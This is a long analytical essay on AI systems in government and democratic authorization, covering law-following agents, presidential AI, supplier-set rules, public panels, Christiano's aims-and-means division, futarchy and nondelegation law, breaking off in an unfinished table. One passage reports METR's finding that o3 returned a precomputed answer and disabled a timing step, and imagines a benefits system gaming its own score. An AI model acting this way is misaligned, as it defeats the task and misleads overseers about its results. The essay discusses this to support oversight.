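A caseworker who receives this order can refuse it, ask for it in writing to gain a week, resign, or tell a journalist. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes what the United States could lose if AI systems replaced people like her. American officials have moral views, legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and possible prosecution under a later president to fear if they agree to. None of this would restrain an AI system unless somebody built these restraints into it. Employees exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison, but developers would build government AI systems to keep secrets. A system could also suspend 40,000 payments before anyone had read the first letter, whereas caseworkers might need two weeks, which would give a tenants' group time to reach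 a court.

Victims may also lose a legal remedy. In an example from *Law-Following AI*, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine protecting his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, he may get nothing. He may be unable to sue the AI system, because the relevant statute allows suits only against a "person," or the medical staff, because they were deceived. In this example, the state itself is immune. A court might still hold whoever put the system in charge liable, but that case would be harder to win.

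However, human officials are an unreliable check. Soldiers carried out the massacre at My Lai before other people exposed it. Officials can also use their freedom to obstruct lawful orders. If voters elect a government to raise housing payments, caseworkers who dislike the policy and leave the forms in a drawer break the chain of democratic authorization. The *Washington Examiner* commentary *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* accepts the complaint that the federal bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire. It reports that agencies had listed 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, about half of them deployed or on trial.

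Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 orders, of which 20 are unlawful. Its officials block half of the unlawful orders and 5% of the lawful ones, so they stop 10 abuses and 49 lawful policies. Replacing them with a system that obeys every order is an improvement only if an abuse does less than about five times as much harm as blocking a lawful policy. The harm from cutting off the opposition's voters before an election would far exceed that threshold. A system that refused the 20 unlawful orders and carried out the other 980 would be better than either the officials or the fully obedient system.

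### A president at every desk

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could let an American president direct the whole executive branch. Rozenshtein is a law professor on leave and, according to the research institute LawAI, a member of the technical staff at the AI company Anthropic. He describes four ways AI could extend what presidents do: more emergencies, automated law enforcement, mass propaganda, and secret military systems that nobody can oversee. His fifth mechanism is control over how officials use the powers the president already has.

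According to the theory of the unitary executive, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. Lawyers have argued over this mainly in cases about firing officials. Rozenshtein thinks the practical limits on that control have mattered more. Nobody can supervise nearly three million employees, and even a diligent president has time for only 20 or 30 major issues.

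An AI model could remove much of that limit. Developers would train it on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and officials would have to check their memos and recommendations with it. It would use his statements about energy to predict his view on a wetlands permit he had never heard of. White House staff would periodically show him a sample of its decisions and correct the model when he disagreed.

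In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith doubts that the government could, within five years, build a model that follows a president's wishes, or that those wishes are always stable enough to learn. Rozenshtein replies that the model needs only to follow the president better than a long line of subordinates does, and that even a 10% more powerful executive would matter a great deal. His reply is most convincing for routine cases. As he says, a model that scores every asylum application would not be hard to build, and a president could then adjust it to approve more or fewer.

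In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) expects the larger change to come from a single model in the Oval Office that collects information from the whole government and advises the president. A president who came to defer to its advice would control everyone below him more tightly but make fewer of the decisions himself.

Goldsmith also asks why tighter control would be bad, since voters elect the president and nobody elects the bureaucracy. The Supreme Court has reasoned similarly, stressing that only the president and vice president are elected by the entire nation. On this view, a system that carries the president's wishes to every official makes government more democratic. In his lecture, Rozenshtein presents this as the absurd conclusion of a bad argument. In the conversation he is more cautious, and says the dispute depends on one's view of the unitary executive and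 of democracy. He describes a rival view that a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service better expresses the people's will.

The democratic reply is strong against officials who block lawful policies because they dislike them. It is much weaker where Congress has already decided, because voters also elect Congress. A system that follows the president past the limits of a statute overrides the voters' other representatives. The wetlands prediction has the same weakness as predicted votes, because the president has not made a decision about the permit. He could approve the model's predictions in advance, but only if he had the power to delegate the decision.

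Tight control is less worrying in a parliamentary system, at least in principle, because parliament can remove a cabinet whose policies it dislikes. But members of parliament need to know what the cabinet is doing, and they often learn this from officials.

### Agents that put the law first

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in government to serve their users only within the law. A "law-following" agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman." Language models can already read statutes and judgments, whereas earlier writers mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Governments would test agents before giving them sensitive work, and courts might set aside official decisions that came from henchmen.

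The proposal bears on authorization because it puts the law ahead of values chosen by the developer. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and many critics concluded that the company was imposing its employees' politics. Laws have a better claim to restrict an official's software because elected legislatures pass them, anyone can look them up, and courts settle disputes about their meaning. An agent that refused to cut off the opposition's districts would be applying a limit set by parliament rather than one chosen by a company.

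The main difficulty is deciding whose interpretation of the law the agent should follow. If it relies on its own, one eccentric reading could spread through a whole government. If it predicts what a court would decide, it has little guidance on the many rules that bind the executive but never reach a court. If it defers to the government's lawyers, the minister only needs to find a lawyer who will approve the order. American presidents can also issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, so a law requiring agents to reject some of them might be unconstitutional. O'Keefe and colleagues do not resolve these questions or the danger that a single district judge could change how every agent behaves.

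Strict obedience can also cause problems. Suppose the Act requires tenants to report any change in income within seven days. Caseworkers have always ignored a raise of two euros, but an agent that follows the text would enforce the rule. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports similar worries about enforcing rules more aggressively than legislators intended. Somebody also has to decide whether agents should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Some workshop participants feared that giving agents legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build them.

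The proposal looks most useful for flagrantly illegal orders, which judges would hardly disagree about, although developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will refuse even those. It wouldn't stop cruel but lawful orders, which human officials sometimes resist. Refusing an order also doesn't tell anyone that the minister gave it. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* asks whether systems could report abuses to Congress automatically. Such a system would answer partly to the legislature, so a government would have little reason to buy it unless the legislature insisted.

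### The supplier as an unseen principal

Whoever a system is supposed to serve, its supplier has influenced what it does through training, rules of behaviour, default settings and refusals. Suppose the supplier's rules require a model to be cautious when information is missing. If 4% of 300,000 housing claims lack a payslip, that instruction affects 12,000 tenants. "Cautious" could mean either stopping their payments or continuing them until the payslip arrives. The ministry may never learn that there was a choice, or that an update has changed which option the model applies.

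Refusals are easier to notice, and in 2026 they led to an open dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Talks failed, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

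Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different legal grounds. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation "unlawful retaliation," as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," according to Formosa Deportiva's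 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The courts were deciding questions about procurement law and free speech, not who should set limits on military AI. Voters did not choose Anthropic to set those limits, but removing the company's limits gives the choice to the Pentagon, and voters gain a say only if Congress or the president is accountable to them for that choice. Congress could settle the matter by writing the two exclusions into law or by rejecting them.

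Henderson's phrase also suggests a distinction between announced limits and unnoticed rules. A company that announces what its product won't do leaves the government free to buy another product, and declining to sell something isn't an exercise of public power. The unnoticed rule about payslips is worse for authorization because nobody in government ever accepted it, even though much less is at stake in each case. The Pentagon also had the money and staff to stop using Claude, while a small welfare ministry might be stuck with its supplier for years.

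### Public input into the supplier's rules

Some companies have asked members of the public to help write their models' rules. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for judging how much power such exercises transfer. Their "Democracy Levels" run from L0 to L5. The processes they mostly have in mind are panels chosen by lottery to represent a population, which hear evidence and deliberate. Applied to the missing payslips, the levels work like this:

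| Level | What the public process does | Who decides about missing payslips |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The supplier |
| L1 | Advises | The supplier, after reading a panel's recommendations |
| L2 | Writes a rule that applies by default | The panel, unless the supplier amends or vetoes the rule under criteria set beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel, if its rule is feasible |
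| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | A panel that must meet whenever, for example, the supplier plans a new model |
| L5 | Also governs the process itself | Public bodies that check one another and decide when and how panels meet |

Most real examples are at the lowest levels. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model. Anthropic edited the results, trained a research model on them, and used one clause in a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues count this as arguably L1, the level they also give Meta's Community Forums on AI. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public, so a high level doesn't make a process democratic. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants were representative and well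 informed, and whether the company can legally and technically bind itself to the result.

In response to the objection that governments should simply regulate, Ovadya and colleagues agree that regulation is crucial but argue that companies know more, can act faster and operate across borders, and that some governments are undemocratic. These are good reasons for companies to consult the public, but they don't show that a panel can authorize a ministry's decisions.

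An L1 panel authorizes nothing, because the company can ignore it. A panel at L3 or above could take real power from the company's managers, which would be an improvement for rules the managers would otherwise set alone. But the tenants whose payments depend on the payslip rule may live in a country with no seats on the panel. Even if their country is represented, most of its citizens had a chance of being selected but no vote on the result. A parliament could give such a panel power over a particular question, whereas a company can hand over only its own decisions.

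A panel with binding powers could even conflict with parliament. If a global panel requires the supplier's models to stop payments when a payslip is missing, and parliament requires the ministry to continue them, the supplier can't comply with both. It would need to exempt decisions that a legislature has already made from the panel's rules. In the payslip case, the ministry could avoid the conflict by writing its own rule under the Act, requiring the supplier to apply it, and publishing it so that parliament can object.

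## Citizens choose the aims, AI chooses the means

A parliament can't debate every rule like the one about missing payslips, and few voters would follow such debates, so large democracies leave most details to people who work on them full time. Since the 1990s, Christiano has argued that citizens can still govern themselves as equals if they choose society's aims and leave the means to others. The same division could limit what an AI system decides. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, suggests that AI policy-making might in theory improve participation and legitimacy if people keep control over society's direction and fundamental goals.

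### Christiano's division of labour

Citizens have jobs and families, which leave them little time for the hard work of politics. Christiano (2012), in *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens*, therefore asks them to choose the society's basic aims without having to know which policies would achieve them. These aims are everything citizens value for its own sake, the limits they place on the state, and the trade-offs between all of these. Parties put together packages of aims, and citizens choose among them at elections. Legislators then bargain with one another and write laws, and officials and experts work out the details. Christiano thinks citizens are still in charge if all of these people faithfully pursue the chosen aims.

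He gives two main reasons for dividing the work this way. People learn about their values and interests through everyday life, but hardly anyone learns labour economics that way. A choice of aims is also much more likely than a theory in social science to favour one group's interests, so people have a stronger claim to an equal vote on aims than on theories.

Citizens stay in charge only under certain conditions. The aims must be definite enough to guide policy, and citizens must decide what gives way when two aims conflict. The people who choose the means must pursue those aims instead of their own. They must also use the best available evidence, although most legislators can't judge it for themselves. Christiano relies on four mechanisms to keep them faithful and well informed:

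- **Solidarity:** people with similar backgrounds or political aims can trust one another even when they can't check one another's work. A trade unionist may trust her party's economist for this reason.
- **Overlapping understanding:** an economist explains a model to a policy analyst, who explains most of it to a minister or a journalist, who explains some of it to voters. At each step, somebody knows enough to catch some of the mistakes.
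- **Competition:** rival parties have experts too, and these experts gain by showing that the government's plan ignores the evidence.
- **Sanctions:** an economist who defends an obvious error loses her reputation, a legislator who abandons the party's aims loses its support, and a government can lose an election.

Together, these mechanisms work like a filter. The pressure they put on a minister keeps him within the range of theories that a substantial part of the economics profession accepts, even though he may not understand why economists reject a theory and may have no good reason to prefer one accepted theory over another. Christiano thinks this can be enough to make his decision legitimate.

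Citizens also influence what the experts know. Researchers who work with unions or tenants' groups learn which problems need studying, and ordinary people's experience sometimes contradicts a theory. Christiano expects that if one class paid for all the research, the research would come to reflect that class's biases. He claims only that a democracy can work this way, and he admits the evidence is incomplete. Parties sometimes end up mainly handing out favours, and he doesn't think the parties and interest groups in his own society adequately represent everyone.

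### An AI system in place of the experts

Suppose parliament sets the aims of housing policy, and an AI system rather than the ministry's economists designs the programme. Christiano doesn't discuss this case, so what follows applies his conditions to it.

Definite aims matter more when AI chooses the means. Economists told to reduce fraud already know that the ministry would reject many ways of doing it. A language model also makes assumptions about what is acceptable, but it acquired them in training and no voter chose them. A simpler optimization program makes no such assumptions, so it gives no weight to anything parliament forgets to mention.

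Solidarity is the basis for trust that weakens most when an AI system replaces a human expert. A tenants' leader who trusts an economist from her own movement has seen the economist work for it for years, perhaps for less money than other jobs would pay. A system whose output expresses the same values gives the leader much less reason for trust, because its output might express the opposite values to the next user.

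**Overlapping understanding** partly survives. Nobody can fully explain how a large model arrived at a proposal, but people can often judge the proposal without knowing that. If the system recommends paying housing support directly to landlords, an economist can ask whether rents would rise, just as she would if a colleague had suggested it. AI systems could even help voters understand the proposal better by explaining the economics at a level that suits each of them. Judging and explaining a proposal are both much harder if it consists of ten thousand small adjustments that nobody could assess one by one.

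**Competition** is still possible if the opposition, universities and tenants' groups can run different systems on the same data. If they all rent one company's model, they face the problem that worries Christiano, research that depends on a single group. **Sanctions** still work on the minister and the supplier, but not on the system itself.

Parliament could filter the system's proposals, adopting only those that a substantial number of independent experts accept. This would stay close to Christiano's model. But if the system were much better than the experts, they would reject some of its best proposals. Parliament would then have to give up those gains or drop the filter, and without the filter citizens would lose one of their main grounds for confidence.

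### The yacht owner and the captain

Some critics doubt that citizens would be in control even if the experts choosing the means were human. In *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher Jason Brennan compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who tells a captain where to sail. The owner can't steer, but he can see whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti. Voters often can't tell so easily whether they got what they voted for. Suppose they elect a Full Employment Party, and four years later unemployment has doubled. The party may have failed, or it may have prevented something even worse. To find out which, voters would need the social science that Christiano says they don't have to learn.

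Christiano answers that voters can rely on warnings from rival experts. If the party's economists used a theory that the profession regards as seriously deficient, rival economists would have every incentive to point this out, and voters could take notice without understanding the theory. He credits this answer to Prijić-Samaržija, the critic who persuaded him that citizens need grounds for confidence. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) suggests evidence such as an institution's reputation or safeguards against lying, which citizens can use even if they can't assess what the experts say. *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (Christiano, 2019) adds that in the rest of their lives people similarly depend on doctors and mechanics whose work they couldn't explain, and do reasonably well when the available cues are good.

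This answers only part of the objection. If no one raises an alarm, voters learn that the party's policy was respectable, but not whether it was the best one available or whether it caused the unemployment. Brennan also doubts that voters can tell good experts from bad ones. Christiano has the better argument on this point, because noticing that nearly all economists condemn a policy is much easier than deciding between two respectable camps.

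The objection is weaker for some AI-executed decisions than for national policy. A ministry can try two versions of a fraud system in randomly chosen districts and compare the results, which nobody can do with a whole country's unemployment. The objection is stronger where the same system chooses a policy and reports on how well it worked. Rival experts would have no independent data, so they might miss failures they would otherwise have warned about.

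Brennan also argues that people can't choose aims sensibly without knowing what they would have to give up for them. Voters who must choose between protecting the environment and economic growth need some idea of how much growth they would lose. Christiano gives experts the job of finding out which trade-offs a society faces, and parties can take account of the findings in their packages. He also expects citizens to rethink their aims once they see what society is like when it pursues them. These are good replies, but they make the division of labour less clear-cut, because citizens and experts have to go back and forth. Citizens can't just state their aims once and leave a system to pursue them.

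Finally, Brennan doubts whether voters are competent to judge even values. He says that many students in introductory courses can't grasp the basics of political philosophy, although their grades depend on it. This is weak evidence, because a student who fails an essay on Rawls may still know how much a month's rent matters to her family. By contrast, Christiano cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who argues that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 did much to improve the economic position of both Black people and poor white people in the American South. This suggests that people who gain the vote can use it to advance their interests, though not that they choose their aims wisely. Christiano also accepts that richer and better-educated voters know more about politics and that politicians respond to them more. This inequality will probably get worse if the choice of aims is buried in a technical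 document.

### An aim inside a technical setting

The division of labour also requires people to be able to tell aims from means. Suppose parliament tells the welfare ministry to "detect fraud effectively." The ministry receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and its engineers can choose between two settings. Setting A flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. Setting B flags 60% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones. The table also shows what happens if the system flags no claims.

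| Setting | Frauds caught | Honest people flagged | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,800 | 9,800 | 90.0% |
| B | 1,200 | 1,960 | 97.2% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |

Moving from B to A catches 600 more frauds and flags 7,840 more honest people, or about 13 for each extra fraud. Parliament didn't say in its instruction whether this is worth it. Two officials who accept every figure in the table can still disagree about which setting is more effective. One who cares most about public money can call A more effective because it catches nine frauds out of ten. One who worries about honest tenants can call B more effective because 38% of the people it flags have committed fraud, compared with 16% for A.

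Even with a price on fraud, the choice of setting depends on how much harm a flag does to an honest person. If the average fraud costs 3,000 euros, the extra 600 are worth 1.8 million euros, and setting A is the better choice only if flagging an honest person does less than about 230 euros of harm. The harm may be lower than that if a caseworker only rechecks a payslip, but it is probably much higher if the tenant loses her rent money for six weeks. Choosing a setting therefore includes deciding what happens to people after the system flags them.

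Members of parliament don't need to understand the software to make this choice. They could decide that the ministry may flag at most ten more honest people for each additional fraud it catches, which would rule out moving from B to A. They would need to specify that the limit applies to each additional fraud, not to the average. Setting A flags an average of 5.4 honest people per fraud, so a limit of ten on the average would allow it, even though moving from B to A flags 13 more honest people for each of the 600 additional frauds it catches.

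Parliament also depends on whoever draws up the options. Suppose the engineers could offer a setting C, which flags 75% of fraudulent claims and 4% of honest ones. It would catch 1,500 frauds and flag 3,920 honest people. Moving from B to C would flag about 6.5 more honest people for each extra fraud caught, so a parliament that accepts up to ten should choose C. If it sees only A and B, it will choose B without knowing that a better option was possible.

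Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, raises a related problem. Citizens in Christiano's scheme choose among packages that other people have prepared, and people often decide differently when the same options are worded differently. "Catches nine frauds out of ten" and "wrongly flags almost 10,000 honest people" both accurately describe setting A. An AI system that prepares and describes the options could influence the choice of aims while formally choosing only the means.

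### Meeting the target and defeating the purpose

The engineers might try to avoid the value judgement by telling the system to judge as many claims correctly as possible. Because 98% of the claims are honest, the system would then do better by flagging nobody, and so detecting no fraud, than by using either setting.

Problems like this arise because nobody can write down everything that parliament wants. Engineers instead choose a measurable target that usually rises when things improve. The target works well enough for the options they had in mind. But an optimizer, a program that searches for whatever scores highest, may consider many options the engineers never thought of, and some of those score well without serving the target's purpose. If the ministry tells a system to cut overpayments by a tenth, for example, the system might lengthen the application form until enough tenants give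 up. The system did exactly what the ministry asked, so the problem doesn't come from hidden information about the system's goals.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the AI evaluation organization METR documented a case of this kind. It asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a piece of code run faster. Instead, the model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it. It also disabled a step that the program needed to measure the time properly. This was only a test, and a benefits system may have fewer ways to tamper with its score. But a system that both decides claims and records which decisions were mistakes could improve its record without improving its decisions.

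Parliament therefore has a difficult choice about how precisely to state an aim. If the aim is vague, the system or its supplier will fill in the value judgements, but if it is precise, the results may fit its wording and not its purpose. The ministry could help prevent this by adding measures, such as the number of eligible tenants who abandon their applications. But it can't anticipate every loophole, so parliament has to review the results regularly and restate the aim when necessary. Elections every four years are too slow for this, because a system could find a loophole within days.

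### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposes a stricter version of the division, which he calls "futarchy." His slogan is that people should vote on values but bet on beliefs. Under the system described in *Futarchy*, elected representatives would define a formal measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. A proposal would become law whenever the market clearly estimated that it would increase the measure.

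The market can make this estimate with bets that are called off if a condition isn't met. Suppose national welfare is measured from 0 to 100, and the proposal is to raise the minimum wage to 15 euros. Some bets pay out according to future welfare if the increase happens, and traders get their money back if it doesn't. Other bets pay out according to future welfare if the increase doesn't happen, and are refunded if it does. If the prices imply a welfare level of 62 with the increase and 60 without it, the increase becomes law. Hanson expects these estimates to be good because people who bet without knowing much lose money and eventually stop. He points out that prices for orange juice futures have improved on the American government's weather forecasts for Florida.

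Futarchy partly answers Brennan's captain objection. Voters don't know what would have happened to unemployment without the Full Employment Party, so they can't tell whether the party caused the rise. The market gives them an estimate of what would have happened. However, nobody can fully check that estimate afterwards, and the same is true of an AI system's forecast of what a law will do. The problem would remain if AI systems placed the bets or replaced the market.

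The proposal's main attraction is that it forces representatives to state their values explicitly. Hanson thinks gross domestic product may be a good enough measure to start with, and that representatives could improve it by including happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. They would have to give each of these a weight. If the measure guided the fraud system, they would also have to put a figure on the harm to an honest tenant whom the system flags. Under Christiano's scheme, a party can complete an election campaign without giving such a figure.

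The results then depend on how welfare is measured, so Hanson proposes some precautions in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013). The agencies that measure welfare should be independent, with enough duplication and monitoring to deter most corruption, and courts should be able to strike down some changes to the definition. The measure can also count certain actions as good or bad in themselves, so it could treat a wrongful eviction as worse than its financial cost. But a policy that exploits a gap in the measure would still become law automatically. In Christiano's scheme, legislators decide whether to pass a policy after seeing the forecast, so they can reject a longer application form because it isn't what they meant by reducing fraud. This seems safer, although it also lets them reject good policies for bad reasons.

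### Which choices have to go back to parliament

One way to find the aims hidden in a system is to ask whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still reasonably disagree about a setting. If a new statistical method catches more fraud, flags fewer honest people and makes nobody else worse off, there is little to disagree about, and the engineers can adopt it. Choosing between settings A and B is different because either choice helps some people at the expense of others.

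Many settings involve some conflict of this kind, and parliament can't vote on all of them. For the division of labour to hold, elected bodies need to decide at least the following:

- what the system is for, and what it must never do, such as treating a claimant's nationality as a sign of fraud;
- how much of one harm is acceptable to prevent another, expressed as a ratio or a permitted range;
- what happens to people whom the system has flagged but nobody has yet checked;
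- how the ministry measures success, and who does the measuring, which should be neither the system nor its supplier;
- whether to change any of these once the results are known.

The ministry can choose the exact setting within the permitted range, as long as it publishes the setting and its effects. Engineers can decide how to process the records and which model to use. If a new model can't stay within the range, the ministry has to go back to parliament.

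A minister could make some of the decisions on the list, since ministers answer to parliament. (Whether the law lets parliament delegate them with little guidance is a separate question.) Parliament has most reason to keep the decision about the acceptable ratio of harms, which determines how many honest people may lose money they are entitled to so that the ministry can catch fraud. A public debate gives those people a chance to object beforehand. Members could compare the settings on a single page showing the frauds caught and the honest people flagged under each. Parliament's own auditors should prepare that page, because the ministry and the supplier may each prefer a particular setting.

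## Nondelegation principles as an analogy

Parliament has good reasons to decide the acceptable ratio of harms itself, and in some countries the constitution may require it to. A nondelegation principle limits which powers a body may delegate, to whom, and with how much guidance. John Locke made the classic argument for such a limit in 1689. He wrote that the people gave the legislature a power to make laws, which does not include a power to make other lawmakers.

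Judges developed these principles for presidents, agencies and companies, and few of their rulings concern software. The principles therefore serve mainly as an analogy for AI. The analogy is useful because courts have spent about a century considering when a legislature has delegated too much power.

### The intelligible principle in American law

The American Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Congress may still leave choices to the president or an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court announced this test in 1928, in *J. W. Hampton v. United States*, when it upheld a law that let the president adjust import duties to offset differences between domestic and foreign production costs.

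The Court has found such a principle missing only twice, both times in 1935. In *Panama Refining*, Congress had let the president ban the transport of certain oil products without saying when or why he should. In *Schechter Poultry*, it had let him approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries, with little guidance beyond the aim of reviving the economy. Keane, who wants a stricter doctrine, points out in *The Nondelegation Doctrine After Loper Bright* that the law in *Schechter* also forbade codes that permitted monopolies or oppressed small firms, and concludes that the judges of 1935 demanded more guidance than their successors do.

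Later decisions have been lenient. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court upheld a law that required an agency to set air-quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health." In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the law let the attorney general decide how new registration rules applied to people convicted of sex offences before the law passed. Four justices voted to uphold it, reading it as an order to apply the rules as soon as feasible. The dissenters replied that feasibility appeared nowhere in the provision.

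The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) gives the fullest recent account of the test. Telephone and internet carriers pay into a fund that subsidizes services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The statute sets no rate, but requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount. The challengers wanted a numerical limit. Justice Kagan, writing for six of the nine justices, answered that "sufficient" rules out collecting too much as well as too little, just as a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people shouldn't order 500 pizzas. A numerical limit, she wrote, might not constrain the agency at all, for example if Congress let it collect any sum up to $5 trillion.

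Lawyers disagree about how much the principle should forbid, as Eskridge and Rao do in *Article I, Section 1*. Rao argues that laws draw their legitimacy from the people's consent, and that a large assembly has to deliberate and compromise, which makes it harder for a small faction to get its way. An agency can make rules without any of this. Eskridge thinks Congress may delegate the power to make binding rules, but he wants courts to check that it did so on purpose and set limits, and that agencies stay strictly within them.

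In February 2026, the Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs without using the intelligible principle test. The majority in *Learning Resources v. Trump* held that a statutory power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) takes this as a sign that the doctrine may matter less in the future.

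The tariff case may still be a closer parallel for AI than the older cases. No president had used the 1977 statute to impose tariffs until 2025, which Chief Justice Roberts found telling. A ministry that newly claimed a law from the 1970s allowed it to automate its policy choices would invite the same suspicion.

### Private delegates

American courts are warier when power goes to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. The Court reasoned that private people often have interests opposed to those of the people they regulate. In 1940, it upheld a later law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them.

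*Consumers' Research* extended this reasoning to a private non-profit company that estimates the carriers' revenues and the subsidy fund's costs each quarter. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamps the company's figures. The Court replied that the figures can't take effect without the agency's approval, and that how readily the agency gives that approval doesn't matter. A low rate of refusals might mean that nobody is paying attention, but it might also mean that the company and the agency settle their differences informally beforehand, or that the task leaves little to argue about.

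Much about delegation to private bodies remains unsettled, as a dispute over horse racing shows. Congress let a private corporation propose safety and anti-doping rules and help the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce them. Congress later gave the FTC authority to reject the corporation's rules, but in June 2026 an appeals court still struck down the enforcement part of the law (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit*, 2026). The court thought the corporation, rather than the FTC, was in charge of enforcement (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Another appeals court rejected a challenge to the same law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, and Oklahoma has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. The government's response, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), describes the corporation as merely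 assisting the FTC.

The disagreement matters for AI because a ministry can write every rule and still lose control of enforcement. A system that picks which 500 of 300,000 tenants to investigate has a good deal of power over tenants, even though it can't change the rules.

### Essential matters and the unbroken chain in Germany

The German Federal Constitutional Court holds that parliament must itself decide essential matters, which are mainly those that affect fundamental rights. In 2003, for example, it ruled that a state could not reject a teacher for wearing a headscarf unless a statute clearly provided for this. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, also requires any statute that lets the government issue regulations to specify their content, purpose and extent. Parliament debates in public and the opposition takes part, so requiring parliament to decide essential matters gives people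 a chance to hear the arguments before a decision restricts their rights.

The court applied this rule to software in 2023. Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws that let the police automatically search large databases for connections. The court found both laws unconstitutional, largely because they allowed intrusive analysis without requiring a serious enough reason. It also said that parliament must itself set the essential limits on which data the police may use and how they may analyze it. Parliament may leave technical details to the administration, but it must then ensure that the administration sets, documents and publishes general criteria.

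Besides the line of content, the court enforces the line of persons that Engel describes, which German lawyers call the unbroken chain of legitimation. In 1995 it objected to a state law that gave boards including staff representatives the final say on too many matters inside government departments, because too few of their members owed their positions to parliament or a minister. The court requires the two lines together to provide enough legitimation, so a strict statute can make up for some weakness in the line of persons.

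The court has also accepted some bodies outside the ordinary hierarchy. In 2002, it upheld water boards in which local users share in decisions, because parliament had defined the boards' tasks and properly appointed officials supervised them. It also valued the boards because they let affected people govern their own affairs. One might try to justify an AI system on the first two grounds, but a scoring system doesn't let tenants govern their own affairs.

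### Meroni and the European Union's agencies

In the 1950s, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme that subsidized scrap metal. An Italian steel company, Meroni, challenged the levy it had to pay. In 1958, the European Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use it had to supervise against objective criteria. It could not delegate discretion so wide that it amounted to making economic policy. The court also ruled that the High Authority could not give the bodies more power than it had itself, as it had done by freeing them from duties such as giving reasons for their decisions.

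These limits protect the balance between the Union's institutions, each of which has its own powers and checks. The court has since applied them less strictly. In 2014, it allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling, a way of betting that prices will fall, because the legislation confined the power to specified emergencies and set out criteria for using it.

In 2024, the court considered a specialized EU board's plan to rescue Banco Popular, a failing Spanish bank. It held that only the Commission's approval gave the plan legal force, so the Commission had to answer for the policy choices in it. The Commission has 24 hours to approve or object to such plans. As in the FCC case, the body that approves is legally responsible, whether or not it had time to form its own view.

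### Four questions about an AI system

Each of these doctrines suggests a question to ask before a ministry gives decisions to an AI system. The first question in the table comes from the German rule, the second from the American test, the third from the private-delegate cases, and the fourth from *Meroni*.

| Question | In the stopped-payment example | What would improve the answer |
|---|---|---|
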